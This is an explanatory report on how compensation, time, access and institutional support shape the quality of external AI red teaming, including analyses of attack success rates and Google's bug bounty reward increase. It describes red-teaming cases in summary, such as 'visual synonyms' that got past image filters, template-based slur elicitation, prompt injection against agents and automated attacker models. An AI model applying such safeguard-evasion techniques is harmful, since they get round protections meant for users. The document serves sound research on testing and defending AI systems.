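# How pay, time and support affect the quality of external AI red teaming

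## What external red teamers do and how their findings are judged

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour. In AI, a tester usually converses with a model, giving it text, speech or images and looking for output it should not produce. External red teaming is done by people who do not work for the system's developer, such as academics, doctors, security professionals, crowdworkers and sometimes any member of the public who turns up.

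Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, contrasts red teaming with benchmark tests. A benchmark runs the same list of prompts on every model, usually automatically, while a red teamer adjusts their approach as results come in. Working conditions might therefore matter, because what a red teamer finds depends on what they know, how long they persist and where they think to look, whereas a benchmark gives much the same score whoever runs it.

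Ofcom divides a red-teaming exercise into planning, attacking, analysing the results and acting on them. For a fictional social media company checking a new chatbot for eating-disorder content, it estimated 143 person-days of work, only 55 of them for running the attacks.

### From a first probe to a written report

OpenAI's model GPT-4o can hold a spoken conversation, and OpenAI wants it to answer in one of its preset voices. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that when outside testers tried the speech feature, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the tester's own voice.

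To turn one such occurrence into a finding, a tester tries to reproduce it, saves the recordings and writes up the case. OpenAI usually asks for a set format: the input and output, the category of problem, a risk level on some scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Here the notes might mention fraud or impersonation. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if none does, whether to write one. In this case they used the testers' data to build safeguards, along with automated tests that detect when the model drifts from its preset voice.

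### Four arrangements

External red teaming arrangements differ in who picks the testers, who pays them and who decides what the public learns.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the testers | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned evaluation: testing under an agreement with the developer | The developer | Usually the developer, though some evaluators take no fee | The developer, or the tester within agreed limits |
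| Bug bounty: a standing or time-limited offer for each valid flaw | The testers choose themselves, within the entry rules | The developer or a sponsor, per flaw | The tester, where the programme's rules allow it |
| Public red-teaming exercise: an event or online challenge, usually with short sessions | The organiser, often by opening the doors to all | The organiser or sponsors, if anyone, often as prizes | Usually the organiser |
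| Unsolicited independent research: testing without any agreement | The researchers themselves | An employer, a grant or nobody | The researchers, at their own risk |

Real programmes don't always fit these distinctions. OpenAI describes giving outside organisations early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, and letting them use their own methods. One such organisation is the nonprofit METR. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Companies can still restrict what METR publishes, even when they pay it no fee. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies supplied internal models and confidential information, and then approved which of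 that information could be published. METR also does unsolicited work. In early 2025 it published evaluations of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, chose a bounty over fixed pay to test its image tools. It worked through HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties, and gave the hackers an initial list of about a hundred forbidden images to try to produce. Ofcom reports that a member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI and still got past the filters through "creativity and persistence". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allow public disclosure, including the security channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It found little evidence that developers themselves publish the reports or pass them to competitors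 whose models might share the flaw.

Public exercises include contests at the hacker conference DEF CON and a demonstration day at the Royal Society in London, for which Meta provided its Llama 2 model. Unsolicited research is often smaller than any of these. Some developers forbid it in their terms of use and may suspend the accounts of people who try it. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and left those models out of the study.

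### The conditions that might matter

Compensation covers both the amount and the form of pay, which can be an hourly wage, a fixed honorarium for taking part, a reward for each valid flaw, or a prize for the best. A bounty and a wage can create quite different incentives even when they cost the developer the same amount.

Time also has two parts, the hours a tester works and the access window, which is the period when the tester can use the model. Ofcom notes that OpenAI's outside experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on GPT-4, spread over six months. A tester who works ten hours over six months has time to think between sessions, which a two-day window would not allow.

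Access and tools cover which version of the model red teamers test, whether its safeguards are on, and what interface, computing power and automated help they have. More access is not always more useful. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal its underlying capabilities, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version may be obsolete by release.

Institutional backing is the most loosely defined of the four conditions. It means the support an organisation gives testers: protection from lawsuits and bans, staff who check and rank reports (triage), a way to reach someone who can fix the problem, and care for people who spend their days reading disturbing material.

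### What makes a finding good

The depth of a finding depends on how severe, novel, reproducible and well explained it is, and each of these is harder to score than it sounds.

Severity is how much harm the flaw could do, and to how many people. It depends on a policy, written or not, about what the system should do. A tester and a developer can disagree about that policy, and also about how likely users are to encounter the flaw. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less inclined to act on a flaw that appears only after a long exchange, such as one of more than 20 turns, because ordinary users seldom go that far. So a tester with a lot of time may find a real flaw that the developer then rates as unlikely to come up.

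A finding is novel if it adds to what the developer already knew. A new kind of failure counts for more than another rewording of a known attack. External red teamers often cannot judge novelty because they do not see the developer's internal list of known problems.

A finding is reproducible if someone else can trigger the flaw again from the written report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the tester reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the tester's location, which matters for local law. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box, so even a good tester can submit a report that lacks information the developer needs.

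Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of flaw that the testing could reveal. Nobody knows every flaw in a large model, so in practice measuring coverage means comparing what the testers tried with a list of risks drawn up beforehand. In their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues call coverage a design decision rather than a discovery, because an exercise cannot rule out harms that its testers were never asked to look for.

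Attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the system produce the unwanted behaviour. It is the easiest of these measures to compute, and people quote it often.

### Why counts and success rates can mislead

Judging testers by their number of findings rewards them for finding whatever is quickest to find. In the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because it was easy to get harmful output there. Their count would be high, even though harder areas might have gone untested. One report of a flaw that nobody had thought of can be worth more than two hundred of these easy findings, but a count gives it the same weight as any one of them.

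Success rates have subtler problems, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes in detail. The biggest is that the rate depends on how many tries each goal gets. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

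They chose 392 because of a published comparison of two ways to get a Llama 2 model past its safeguards. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each prompt and in effect counted a success if any of them worked, while the other had one try. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they gave a smaller Llama 2 model undisguised prompts 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. The model complied at least once for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 sophisticated attacks in another group's study had scored 88%, although the two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

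A success rate that counts a goal as met after one successful attempt is a problem for studies of working conditions. A tester with ten times the hours makes more attempts, so the rate will rise even if the tester learns nothing. The extra attempts have some value, but they don't make the testing deeper.

The prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a set of ten requests about political activity that were supposed to be forbidden. They judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. A model that helps with the harmless requests gets a worse safety score for doing so.

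The reported success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and mistakes a share f of failures for successes. The reported rate will then average tα + f(1 − α). For example, suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems. If the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the first system, it reports 60%. If it has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second, it reports 46%. The second system looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

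None of this applies to red teaming that aims only to show that a flaw exists. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a single worked example proves existence and needs no denominator. Much of what outsiders contribute, including the voice imitation, is of this kind, so severity, novelty and reproducibility are better ways to judge their work than any rate. Anyone who does report a rate should include the testers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues, whose 2026 paper includes simulated attacks that varied only the instructions, call a rate uninterpretable without them.

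### What programmes offer in practice

The same paper reviews 228 works on AI red teaming, 38 about manual testing and 190 about automated methods. It sorts them along thirteen dimensions, including the testers' expertise, resource limits and incentives. Engagements with human testers lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers added tighter limits, such as a cap of 30 words per message or a score of zero for anyone who took too many turns.

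Incentives included fixed payments, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety. The amounts ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts.

These are the ends of a range, and it is hard to tell what lies between them. An appendix sorts only nine of the manual works by duration: two lasted under an hour, four between hours and days, and three for weeks. It sorts fourteen by incentive, twelve with money and two without. Presumably many of the other works never stated their terms. Among the six industry and public exercises in their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that organisers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowdsourced testers but not for subject experts, so information is scarcest for the programmes that probably pay best. The 2026 review catalogues how people organised red teaming but does not relate pay or hours to the quality of what the testers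 found.

### Why comparing programmes does not isolate a cause

Comparing a well-paid programme with a badly paid one does not isolate the effect of pay if the participants, tasks and working time also differ. All three differ between the two ends of the pay range in Feffer and colleagues' review. The $38 went to people in South Korea with first-hand experience of stereotyping, who spent under an hour trying to draw biased replies from chatbots. The $2,000 went to cybersecurity professionals, who spent ten hours competing with an AI agent to attack computer systems, not an AI model, and had to file formal vulnerability reports.

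Isolating the effect of pay is also difficult, though less so, when the programmes compared are more alike. According to Ofcom, experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI earned roughly $100 an hour, while 324 crowdworkers who tested Anthropic's models earned $15 to $20. If the experts found deeper flaws, the higher pay is one possible reason, but so is their knowledge of their fields. A 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues found that such differences tend to occur together. Crowdsourced teams worked under time limits through a standard interface, while expert teams had fewer limits on time and computing power and sometimes got models without safeguards. The experts explored risks in more detail, which Feffer and colleagues attribute both to who they were and to the resources and access they had. There are too few programmes, with too many differences between them, for statistical adjustment to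 separate the causes.

Pay is a further complication because raising it may make the same person try harder or bring in a different person. An organiser deciding whether to raise a bounty can reasonably count both as benefits. But a higher fee alone does not provide the early access and extra time that happened to come with somebody else's better-paid contract.

To test the effect of pay or hours cleanly, researchers would recruit one pool of testers, give them all the same model, tools and instructions, and assign pay or hours at random. The people grading the reports would not know which tester got what. Such experiments are rare in AI red teaming. The nearest substitutes are software bounties in which a company changed only the reward, and citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lottery study an issue before making recommendations. These can come closer to isolating the effect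 of a single condition, but they involve a different task.

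## Five views on what limits the quality of outside testing

Without such experiments, people who run, study or take part in outside testing have argued from experience and from neighbouring fields, especially software security. Five recurring positions differ over what most limits quality: a shortage of the right people, of expert time and access, of freedom to report, of preparation, or of attempted attacks.

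### Pay for results

A developer that hires testers has to guess who will find flaws. Supporters of bounties doubt that anyone can guess well. They would rather let testers decide for themselves whether to take part, and then pay the ones who succeed.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed extending bug bounties from software security to AI. They thought outsiders had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems in a company's AI system, and no formal way to report what they found. Even so, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients, and consumers had drawn attention to other failures through social media and the press. A bounty would pay people like these and give them a place to report flaws, so the developer might learn of a flaw before the press did. In software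 security, bounties also give hackers a legal alternative to selling what they find.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) makes the case for a crowd over a few very good hackers. It builds on an older theory that each researcher has a different mix of skills and habits, and so tries things nobody else would. In its model, a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme shrinks by a constant factor β, below one, with every find. The probability that someone stops after exactly k bugs is β^k(1 − β), and the average number found is β/(1 − β). If β were 0.8, each person would find four bugs on average, so a company that wanted forty would need about ten people, and more if their finds overlapped.

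The size of the reward matters in this model because researchers compare programmes. Their expected payoff from continuing is the chance of finding another bug multiplied by the reward for it. If the chance falls faster than the reward rises, they do better to move to a newer programme where easy bugs remain. So a company whose products become more secure has to pay more to keep their attention. Google gave much the same reason when it raised its rewards by up to five times in 2024, to a maximum of $151,515. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, two Google engineers said that finding bugs now took much longer.

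Another view is that outside testing depends on trust. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), software companies and outside security researchers began as antagonists. Bounties served both sides, because researchers got paid and companies got time to fix a flaw before the public heard about it.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers pilot bounties for bias and safety, with rates based on severity. They thought a developer might sometimes pay for reports of a flaw it can't yet fix, because users benefit from an accurate account of a system's limits. They also cautioned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance, and that badly specified bounties could draw talented people into the wrong work.

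Some supporters of safety bounties complain that the rules are too narrow. The public programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in March covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this far too strict and argues that a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need only one successful attempt. OpenAI's rule presumably spares its staff from checking flukes, but it also excludes a severe flaw that appears one time in ten. Bounties that require reproducibility may therefore miss some severe flaws.

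*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that bounty hunters usually have access to a model only through its public API, and that it is unclear how much this hampers them.

### Equip chosen experts

A doctor reading a chatbot's medical advice can spot an error that a skilled hacker would miss, because someone who treats patients knows where a model is likely to fail. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how practitioners think about red teaming. One interviewee, Roxana, who works in both medicine and machine learning, said that a model's performance on medical licensing questions does not really reflect the practice of medicine. Another, Zhì, complained of "a lack of respect for expertise in testing" and asked why anyone should trust results from people picked off the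 street.

OpenAI's stated reasons for using outside experts are similar. Ahmad and colleagues give four: to discover new risks, to attack existing safeguards, to add specialist knowledge, and to get an assessment from people with less of a stake in the result. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a category of "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before release.

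A benchmark can measure only what somebody has already thought to measure, so when a model gains a new ability, such as running code or editing part of an image, there may be no reliable benchmark for it and a person has to explore it. Ahmad and colleagues expect this exploration to get harder as models improve, because safeguards will take more effort to break and judging whether an answer is dangerous will take more knowledge. For example, a layperson could get a model to write out a hazardous laboratory procedure and not realise that it would work.

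Experts also need things only the developer can provide, such as early versions without safeguards, although these tend to be harder to use. A version with some safeguards shows what the model refuses. Only the released product has every protection, including the systems that detect and respond to misuse, but the public can already use it by then.

On this view, time matters because this kind of knowledge accumulates. Emma, an academic who had red teamed for several companies under contract, told Singh and colleagues that she learned more from each model and got better at going into depth. Specialist evaluators such as METR can also build up experience by working with several companies. If depth comes from this sort of learning, a few good testers with weeks to work should find more than a large group with an afternoon.

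The remedy is to start from the threats that matter for a particular model, choose people who understand those threats, and give those people the right version of the model, clear instructions and a suitable interface. This is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that organisations with fewer resources may not manage it at scale. They recommend turning the experts' findings into automated tests that a company can rerun. They also worry about favouritism, because an expert who sees a model early may get a head start in their own research or business.

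### Protect independent outsiders

The company that picks the experts also decides what they test. At OpenAI, internal teams generally set the first priorities. Advocates of independent research think that this dependence on the company and the legal risk of working without a contract together limit outside testing more than any lack of skill does.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, is mainly about researchers who test without a contract. A developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and read broadly, those words cover much ordinary testing. Singh and colleagues note that when they were writing, US law did not protect good-faith testers, so a researcher who broke the terms risked a lawsuit as well as a ban. Researchers also lack clear guidance on what to report and to whom. As a result, many keep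 flaws to themselves, or tell only one developer when several have models with the same weakness.

A contract gives red teamers permission to test, but the confidentiality agreement that comes with it can discourage them from reporting what they find. Companies ask for these agreements so that they can safely share unfinished models with testers. Some contracted red teamers told Singh and colleagues that they had decided not to discuss a safety issue with the company that hired them, because they wanted to be free to speak or write about it later without breaking their agreement.

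Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that most organisations that red team their systems have strong incentives not to share what they find. On this reasoning, higher fees from developers could make this problem worse, because a tester who depends on them has more to lose by annoying the client. An AI policy expert whom Singh and colleagues call Philip suggested paying testers from public and philanthropic funds instead.

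Longpre and Appel ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. They also want a reporting channel that accepts anonymous reports, rewards for safety flaws as well as security ones, and a central body that would pass each report to every affected company.

Independence also has drawbacks. Singh and colleagues, drawing on writing about red teams in other fields, warn that testers can be so close to an institution that they adopt its assumptions, or so far from it that their findings are irrelevant. Compulsory disclosure might also lead companies to run fewer or easier tests.

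### Prepare and pay the public

At DEF CON in 2023, a community college student known as GNAReddy asked a model about a home town in India that, according to the student, even Google has no information about. The model gave only a general answer. A developer's own staff would probably not have asked that question, and few could have judged the answer. Singh and colleagues call the student's knowledge cultural expertise and place it alongside expertise in AI and in a professional field.

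*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why in-house teams miss harms of this kind. They may know too much about the system to test it blind, they tend to use the developer's categories of harm rather than the ones users would choose, and their members are often too alike. The paper adds that the standard lists of AI risks are too general for most places, which have their own norms and ways of speaking. Several of its writers work at Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public exercises.

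Singh and colleagues largely blame working conditions when crowds produce shallow findings. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, sometimes wrote a template asking for an insulting term for a group that starts with a given letter, then swapped in new groups and letters without much thought about whether the attack was useful. Singh and colleagues consider such shortcuts inevitable for people trying to make a living from low-paid tasks. If that is right, the poor quality of some crowd work is weak evidence about what the same people could do with better pay and more time. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) similarly treats red teaming as a kind of labour that depends on who does it and in what institution.

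The other explanation is lack of preparation. Whistledown, who took part in an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, put the skill level in the room at "level zero to level one". Whistledown thought good teaching should build up gradually, as a baby moves from milk to solid food, and that the event had tried to serve caviar.

People who hold this view would therefore pay participants for more than the time they spend typing. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recommends that pay reflect participants' mental effort, emotional labour and knowledge from experience. It also recommends teaching them beforehand, screening for psychological risk and looking after them afterwards. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) would involve people with lived experience in designing an evaluation and interpreting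 its results, as well as collecting the data.

Kennedy and colleagues want public bodies to run open exercises, and their own programme shows that an open exercise can still select its testers. They enrolled 457 US residents in an online round, then drew the team for an in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers.

Within this camp, Singh and colleagues accept that public events may not uncover the new failures that security professionals are looking for. They value the events more for teaching people how AI systems fail and for showing what different communities regard as harmful. They also object that the public usually gets to test a system only after a company has built it. Kennedy and colleagues make the stronger claim that public exercises can produce meaningful results about the systems themselves, and this is the claim that evidence on the quality of findings can test.

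### Automate the search

Fees, contracts and training matter only as long as people write the attacks. A company can also have one model attack another. Singh and colleagues describe an early version of this method, in which Google DeepMind used a language model to write provocative prompts and a second program to judge whether the replies were offensive. Google DeepMind tried roughly ten times as many prompts this way as Anthropic's crowdworkers had. The method also led the researchers to an offensive joke that appeared hundreds of times in the target model's training data.

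Automated attackers could produce plenty of attacks, but according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), they tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that didn't work. A program rewarded only for success is likely to settle on the first trick that succeeds. OpenAI therefore had a capable model generate goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and then trained a separate model to achieve them. It rewarded this second model both for succeeding and for differing from its own past attempts.

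OpenAI reported that more capable AI helps with inventing attack goals, judging whether attacks succeed and recognising how varied they are. This is much of the case for automation, because each new generation of models can supply a better attacker, while an hour of human testing may find less as safeguards improve. Automation also spares people from reading some disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues hope it will free human testers for the areas where they add most.

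Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that doubling a tester's fee or hours would make little difference, because the company could buy far more attempts from a machine for the same money. OpenAI did not go that far in 2024. It kept using outside experts and presented human and automated testing as complementary, with people contributing knowledge of particular fields and cultures. Practitioners also told Singh and colleagues that it was hard to justify decisions on automated findings alone. But OpenAI's account of what machines did badly is two years old, and models have improved a lot since.

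### Which views fit together, and where they part

Few people hold only one of these views. Brundage and colleagues recommended red teams and independent audits alongside bounties. Longpre and Appel want both legal protection and rewards, which go together because a bounty hunter needs permission to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both paid for results and chose its experts. It offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant to find a single prompt that would make the model answer all five of the program's biological safety questions.

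Other views are harder to combine. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, people accepted into that programme had to sign a confidentiality agreement, which defenders of independence object to. Developers will probably always attach such conditions to unreleased models, so the experts with the deepest access are likely to have the least freedom to publish. Bounties are also hard to combine with the effort to prepare the public, because a reward for each flaw doesn't pay beginners for the weeks they spend learning. It may also encourage the hurry that Singh and colleagues blame for shallow crowd work.

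The views also lead to different ways of spending a testing budget. A developer that can pay for 400 hours of testing could hire ten people for 40 hours each or forty people for ten hours each. The model from Maillart and colleagues supports hiring forty, since each person soon runs out of things to find. People who think expertise matters most would hire ten, as would those who think lay people need time to learn. Each side could be right about a different kind of flaw. Published accounts are little help in comparing the options, because none of the case studies Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 gave the full cost of the work.

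Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do larger rewards bring deeper findings, and not only more reports? | Raise bounties | Spend the money on time, access or preparation |
| Does payment per flaw push testers towards quick finds? | Use wages or honoraria for slow, uncertain work | Bounties can pay for deep work as well |
| Do the same testers keep finding new kinds of flaw as their hours increase? | Give fewer people longer | Recruit more people for shorter periods |
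| Do special access and tools reveal flaws that the public version hides? | Contracts may be worth their restrictions | Outsiders can do much of the work without a contract |
| Do legal protection and independence change what testers look for? | Protection can improve the findings themselves | Protection mainly affects what reaches developers and the public |
| Can lay people, with preparation, find severe flaws that experts miss? | Pay for their learning and support | Use public exercises mainly for education and consultation |
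| Can automated testers find new kinds of flaw, and not only variants of old ones? | The conditions of human testers matter less | People still have to make the first discovery |

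## Whether higher rewards bring better findings

In July 2024, Google raised the bug bounty rewards for its main websites and services. It had hardly changed those rewards since 2013, and it left the rates in some of its other bounty programmes alone. The increase is closer to an experiment on pay than anything yet done in AI red teaming. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies it using Google's internal records. All six researchers have a Google affiliation, and TechRadar names one of them, Krzysztof Kotowicz, as one of the engineers who announced the increase.

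### What Google changed and what it received

The largest posted reward is for remote code execution, which means getting one of Google's servers to run the attacker's program. Google raised this reward from $31,337 to $101,010 for its most sensitive sites. For the same sites, it raised the reward for a flaw that gave unrestricted access to a database from $13,337 to $75,000. It kept roughly the old amounts for the least important sites.

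Wang and colleagues counted bugs rather than reports, because one report can expose several bugs and most expose none. They collected every distinct bug that Google's reviewers classed as a vulnerability between January 2023 and December 2024, a total of 957 bugs from 487 researchers. They excluded bugs found through special grants or in-person events. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from two programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same, one for ways of abusing Google's products and one for its open-source software.

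After the increase, Google received an average of 12.9 more bugs a month, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 22.0. Based on the total number of bugs, that is a rise from about 37 a month to about 50. The comparison programmes rose from 14.9 to 16.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How strongly the findings responded

Economists measure how supply responds to price with the elasticity of supply, which here is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in the reward. An elasticity of 1 means findings grow in proportion to the reward. If the elasticity is below 1, each extra bug costs more than the last.

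Google's reviewers mark bug reports of exceptional quality, which are often also novel, as "high merit". Google received 1.50 of these a month before the reward increase and 4.67 after it, a rise of 211%. The average reward for one rose 157%, from $5,064 to $13,017. Dividing 211 by 157 gives an elasticity of 1.34. These figures come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version had 5.66 reports a month and an average reward of $11,567 after the increase, which gives an elasticity of 2.16, with an interval from 0.70 to 9.00. The response may therefore have been more than proportional, but the exact elasticity is too uncertain to rely on.

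Wang and colleagues used two other labels for valuable bugs, tier and severity. Tier describes where the bug is, and severity describes what the attack can do. Tier 0, the top tier, covers sites where a critical flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account. A bug can rate high on one label and low on the other. For example, a modest flaw on the log-in page is in the top tier but isn't severe.

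| Bugs | Monthly number before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 to about 50 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 to about 16 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.50 to 4.67 | 1.34 |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 to 3.33 | 7.24 |

The very high Tier 0 elasticity is based on very few bugs. Researchers found six in the earlier 18 months (0.33 a month) and twenty in the later six months (3.33 a month). The interval for the elasticity runs from 2.20 to 32.44. If researchers had found twelve Tier 0 bugs in the earlier period, at the same average reward, the elasticity would be about 3.2.

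Wang and colleagues conclude that the increase in rewards brought in more high-value bugs. This holds for tier and merit, as Google got more bugs in the areas it cares about most, and better reports. Severe bugs also grew somewhat faster than bugs in general, but their share of the total rose by only about four percentage points, which is within the range of chance. There is therefore no clear evidence that the typical bug was more dangerous. The higher rewards seem to have affected where people looked more than the severity of what they found.

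Another limitation is that the elasticities use the average reward Google actually paid, which depends on the mix of bugs as well as the posted rates. In the comparison programmes, the average payout rose by 76% although Google had not changed the posted rewards. When more people report top-tier bugs, the average payout rises and makes the elasticity's denominator larger, so the overall elasticity of 0.21 probably understates the response to posted rewards.

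An older study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), produced a similar estimate from HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020, where the median bounty was about $367. Its estimated elasticity was 0.1 to 0.2, so a 10% higher bounty was associated with 1% to 2% more valid reports. Sridhar and Ng concluded that money was not most hackers' main motive. But they had no measure of the reports' severity, and thought this probably made their estimate too low.

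### Who responded

More findings can come from existing participants or from new ones. Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted a report before the reward increase, from newcomers.

Veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than in the preceding six months, but not unusually many bugs overall. This suggests they moved their effort towards the better-paid targets. Presumably many of them could have found such bugs earlier but had not thought it worth the time.

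The number of newcomers each month stayed roughly flat, and most never found a valid bug. But a small group who arrived after the increase were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers. Wang and colleagues checked that the difference did not come from one exceptional person. They could not tell whether these newcomers were more skilled, worked harder because of the money, or had come from another company's programme.

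To explain the pattern, they suggest that there are two kinds of searcher. Incidental searchers find a bug while using a product for another purpose. They need enough money to make it worth reproducing the bug and writing it up, but paying them more than that changes little. Professional searchers treat bug hunting as a significant activity, often a source of income, and compare what different targets pay. Most participants are incidental, so a large rise in rewards can bring in better work without changing the number of participants. Programme managers at HackerOne gave Sridhar and Ng a similar account, saying that beginners want exposure and care little about the size of the reward, while the best hackers have other options and care more about it.

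This explanation is plausible, but the data don't cover people's jobs or what they earn elsewhere. If it is right, a developer that raises its top rewards should judge the result by a handful of productive people rather than by how many sign up.

### Whether the money caused the change

A comparison of averages before and after July 2024 could reflect a trend that had already begun, so Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before the increase and another to the counts after it, then measured the gap between the lines at July. For all bugs the gap was 13.1 a month, but the interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so there may have been no jump.

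Because a serious bug can take months to find, the effect of higher rewards may appear gradually, so the researchers also tested whether the slope changed. High-merit bugs showed no clear jump in July but a clearly steeper climb afterwards, consistent with delayed discoveries. Tier 0 bugs showed both a jump and a steeper climb. For all bugs together, the change in slope was also uncertain, and the researchers could not confirm either effect with more robust tests.

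The deeper trouble is that this was a single event at a single company, with six months of data after it, and other things changed in those months too:

- Google split off its Cloud programme in October. According to Google (2025), it also redrew the product tiers, which put more than 150 Cloud products in the top two. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, 500 bugs remained and the overall increase disappeared. The increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs survived. A large grant in December may have hidden part of the overall effect by drawing top researchers away.
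- The July change brought in a multiplier for report quality. Google's rules pay 1.5 times the standard reward for a report that includes a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix, and half the standard reward for a poor one. Some of the rise in high-merit reports may therefore come from better writing-up. That is a real gain in depth, but a developer could get it without tripling the top reward.
- Google widened its description of the top tier to include flaws with "global impact", such as a bug in code that many other websites embed. If reviewers labelled older bugs by the older description, part of the jump from six to twenty is a change of label.
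- Rewards rose elsewhere at Google. The programme for mobile apps announced increases of up to tenfold in some categories in April 2024, according to Google's news page for bug hunters. This could have drawn researchers away from the main programme, or drawn more of them to Google in general.

Tier 1 covers sites that hold particularly sensitive data. Its posted rewards for the worst kinds of attack rose by exactly as much as those for Tier 0, but the number of Tier 1 bugs did not rise by a statistically significant amount. If reward size alone determined how many bugs were found, we would expect a result closer to that for Tier 0.

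Wang and colleagues also had no data on the number of bugs left to find, which changes whenever Google releases new code. They knew of no major reward increase at competing programmes, but could not check every programme or the brokers who buy bugs for other purposes.

An appendix extends the counts to September 2025. The total kept growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year, possibly because researchers had already found the more accessible ones. By then the comparison programmes no longer worked as a control, because Google had added AI products to one of them and bug reports there rose as well. More newcomers joined in 2025, possibly because the higher rewards took time to attract them or because AI tools for finding bugs had improved. SecurityWeek reports that Google has since reworked its Chrome and Android rewards because so many people use such tools, and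 that for Android it now favours flaws that are hard to find with them. Given these changes, an elasticity from 2024 may already be out of date.

The higher rewards most likely redirected skilled people towards the best-paid targets, but the size of that effect is much less certain.

### New searchers or more from the old ones

A developer with more money can raise rewards for its existing testers or recruit more of them. Maillart and colleagues lean towards recruiting. Across 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many reported bugs (bugs scaled with the number of researchers to the power 1.10). This is only a correlation. A large company with a lot of code probably attracts more researchers and also has more bugs to find.

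They also found that discoveries fall off after a programme's launch, roughly as time to the power −0.4. At that rate, a programme receives a quarter as many bugs in week 32 as in week one. Researchers had good reason to move on to other programmes. Within one programme, a researcher's expected payoff scaled as the bug's rank to the power −0.45, which makes it about a third as large for the tenth bug as for the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly with rank.

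New programmes therefore compete with old ones. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to an existing programme. Sridhar and Ng used a larger dataset that included private programmes and found no statistically significant effect of this kind.

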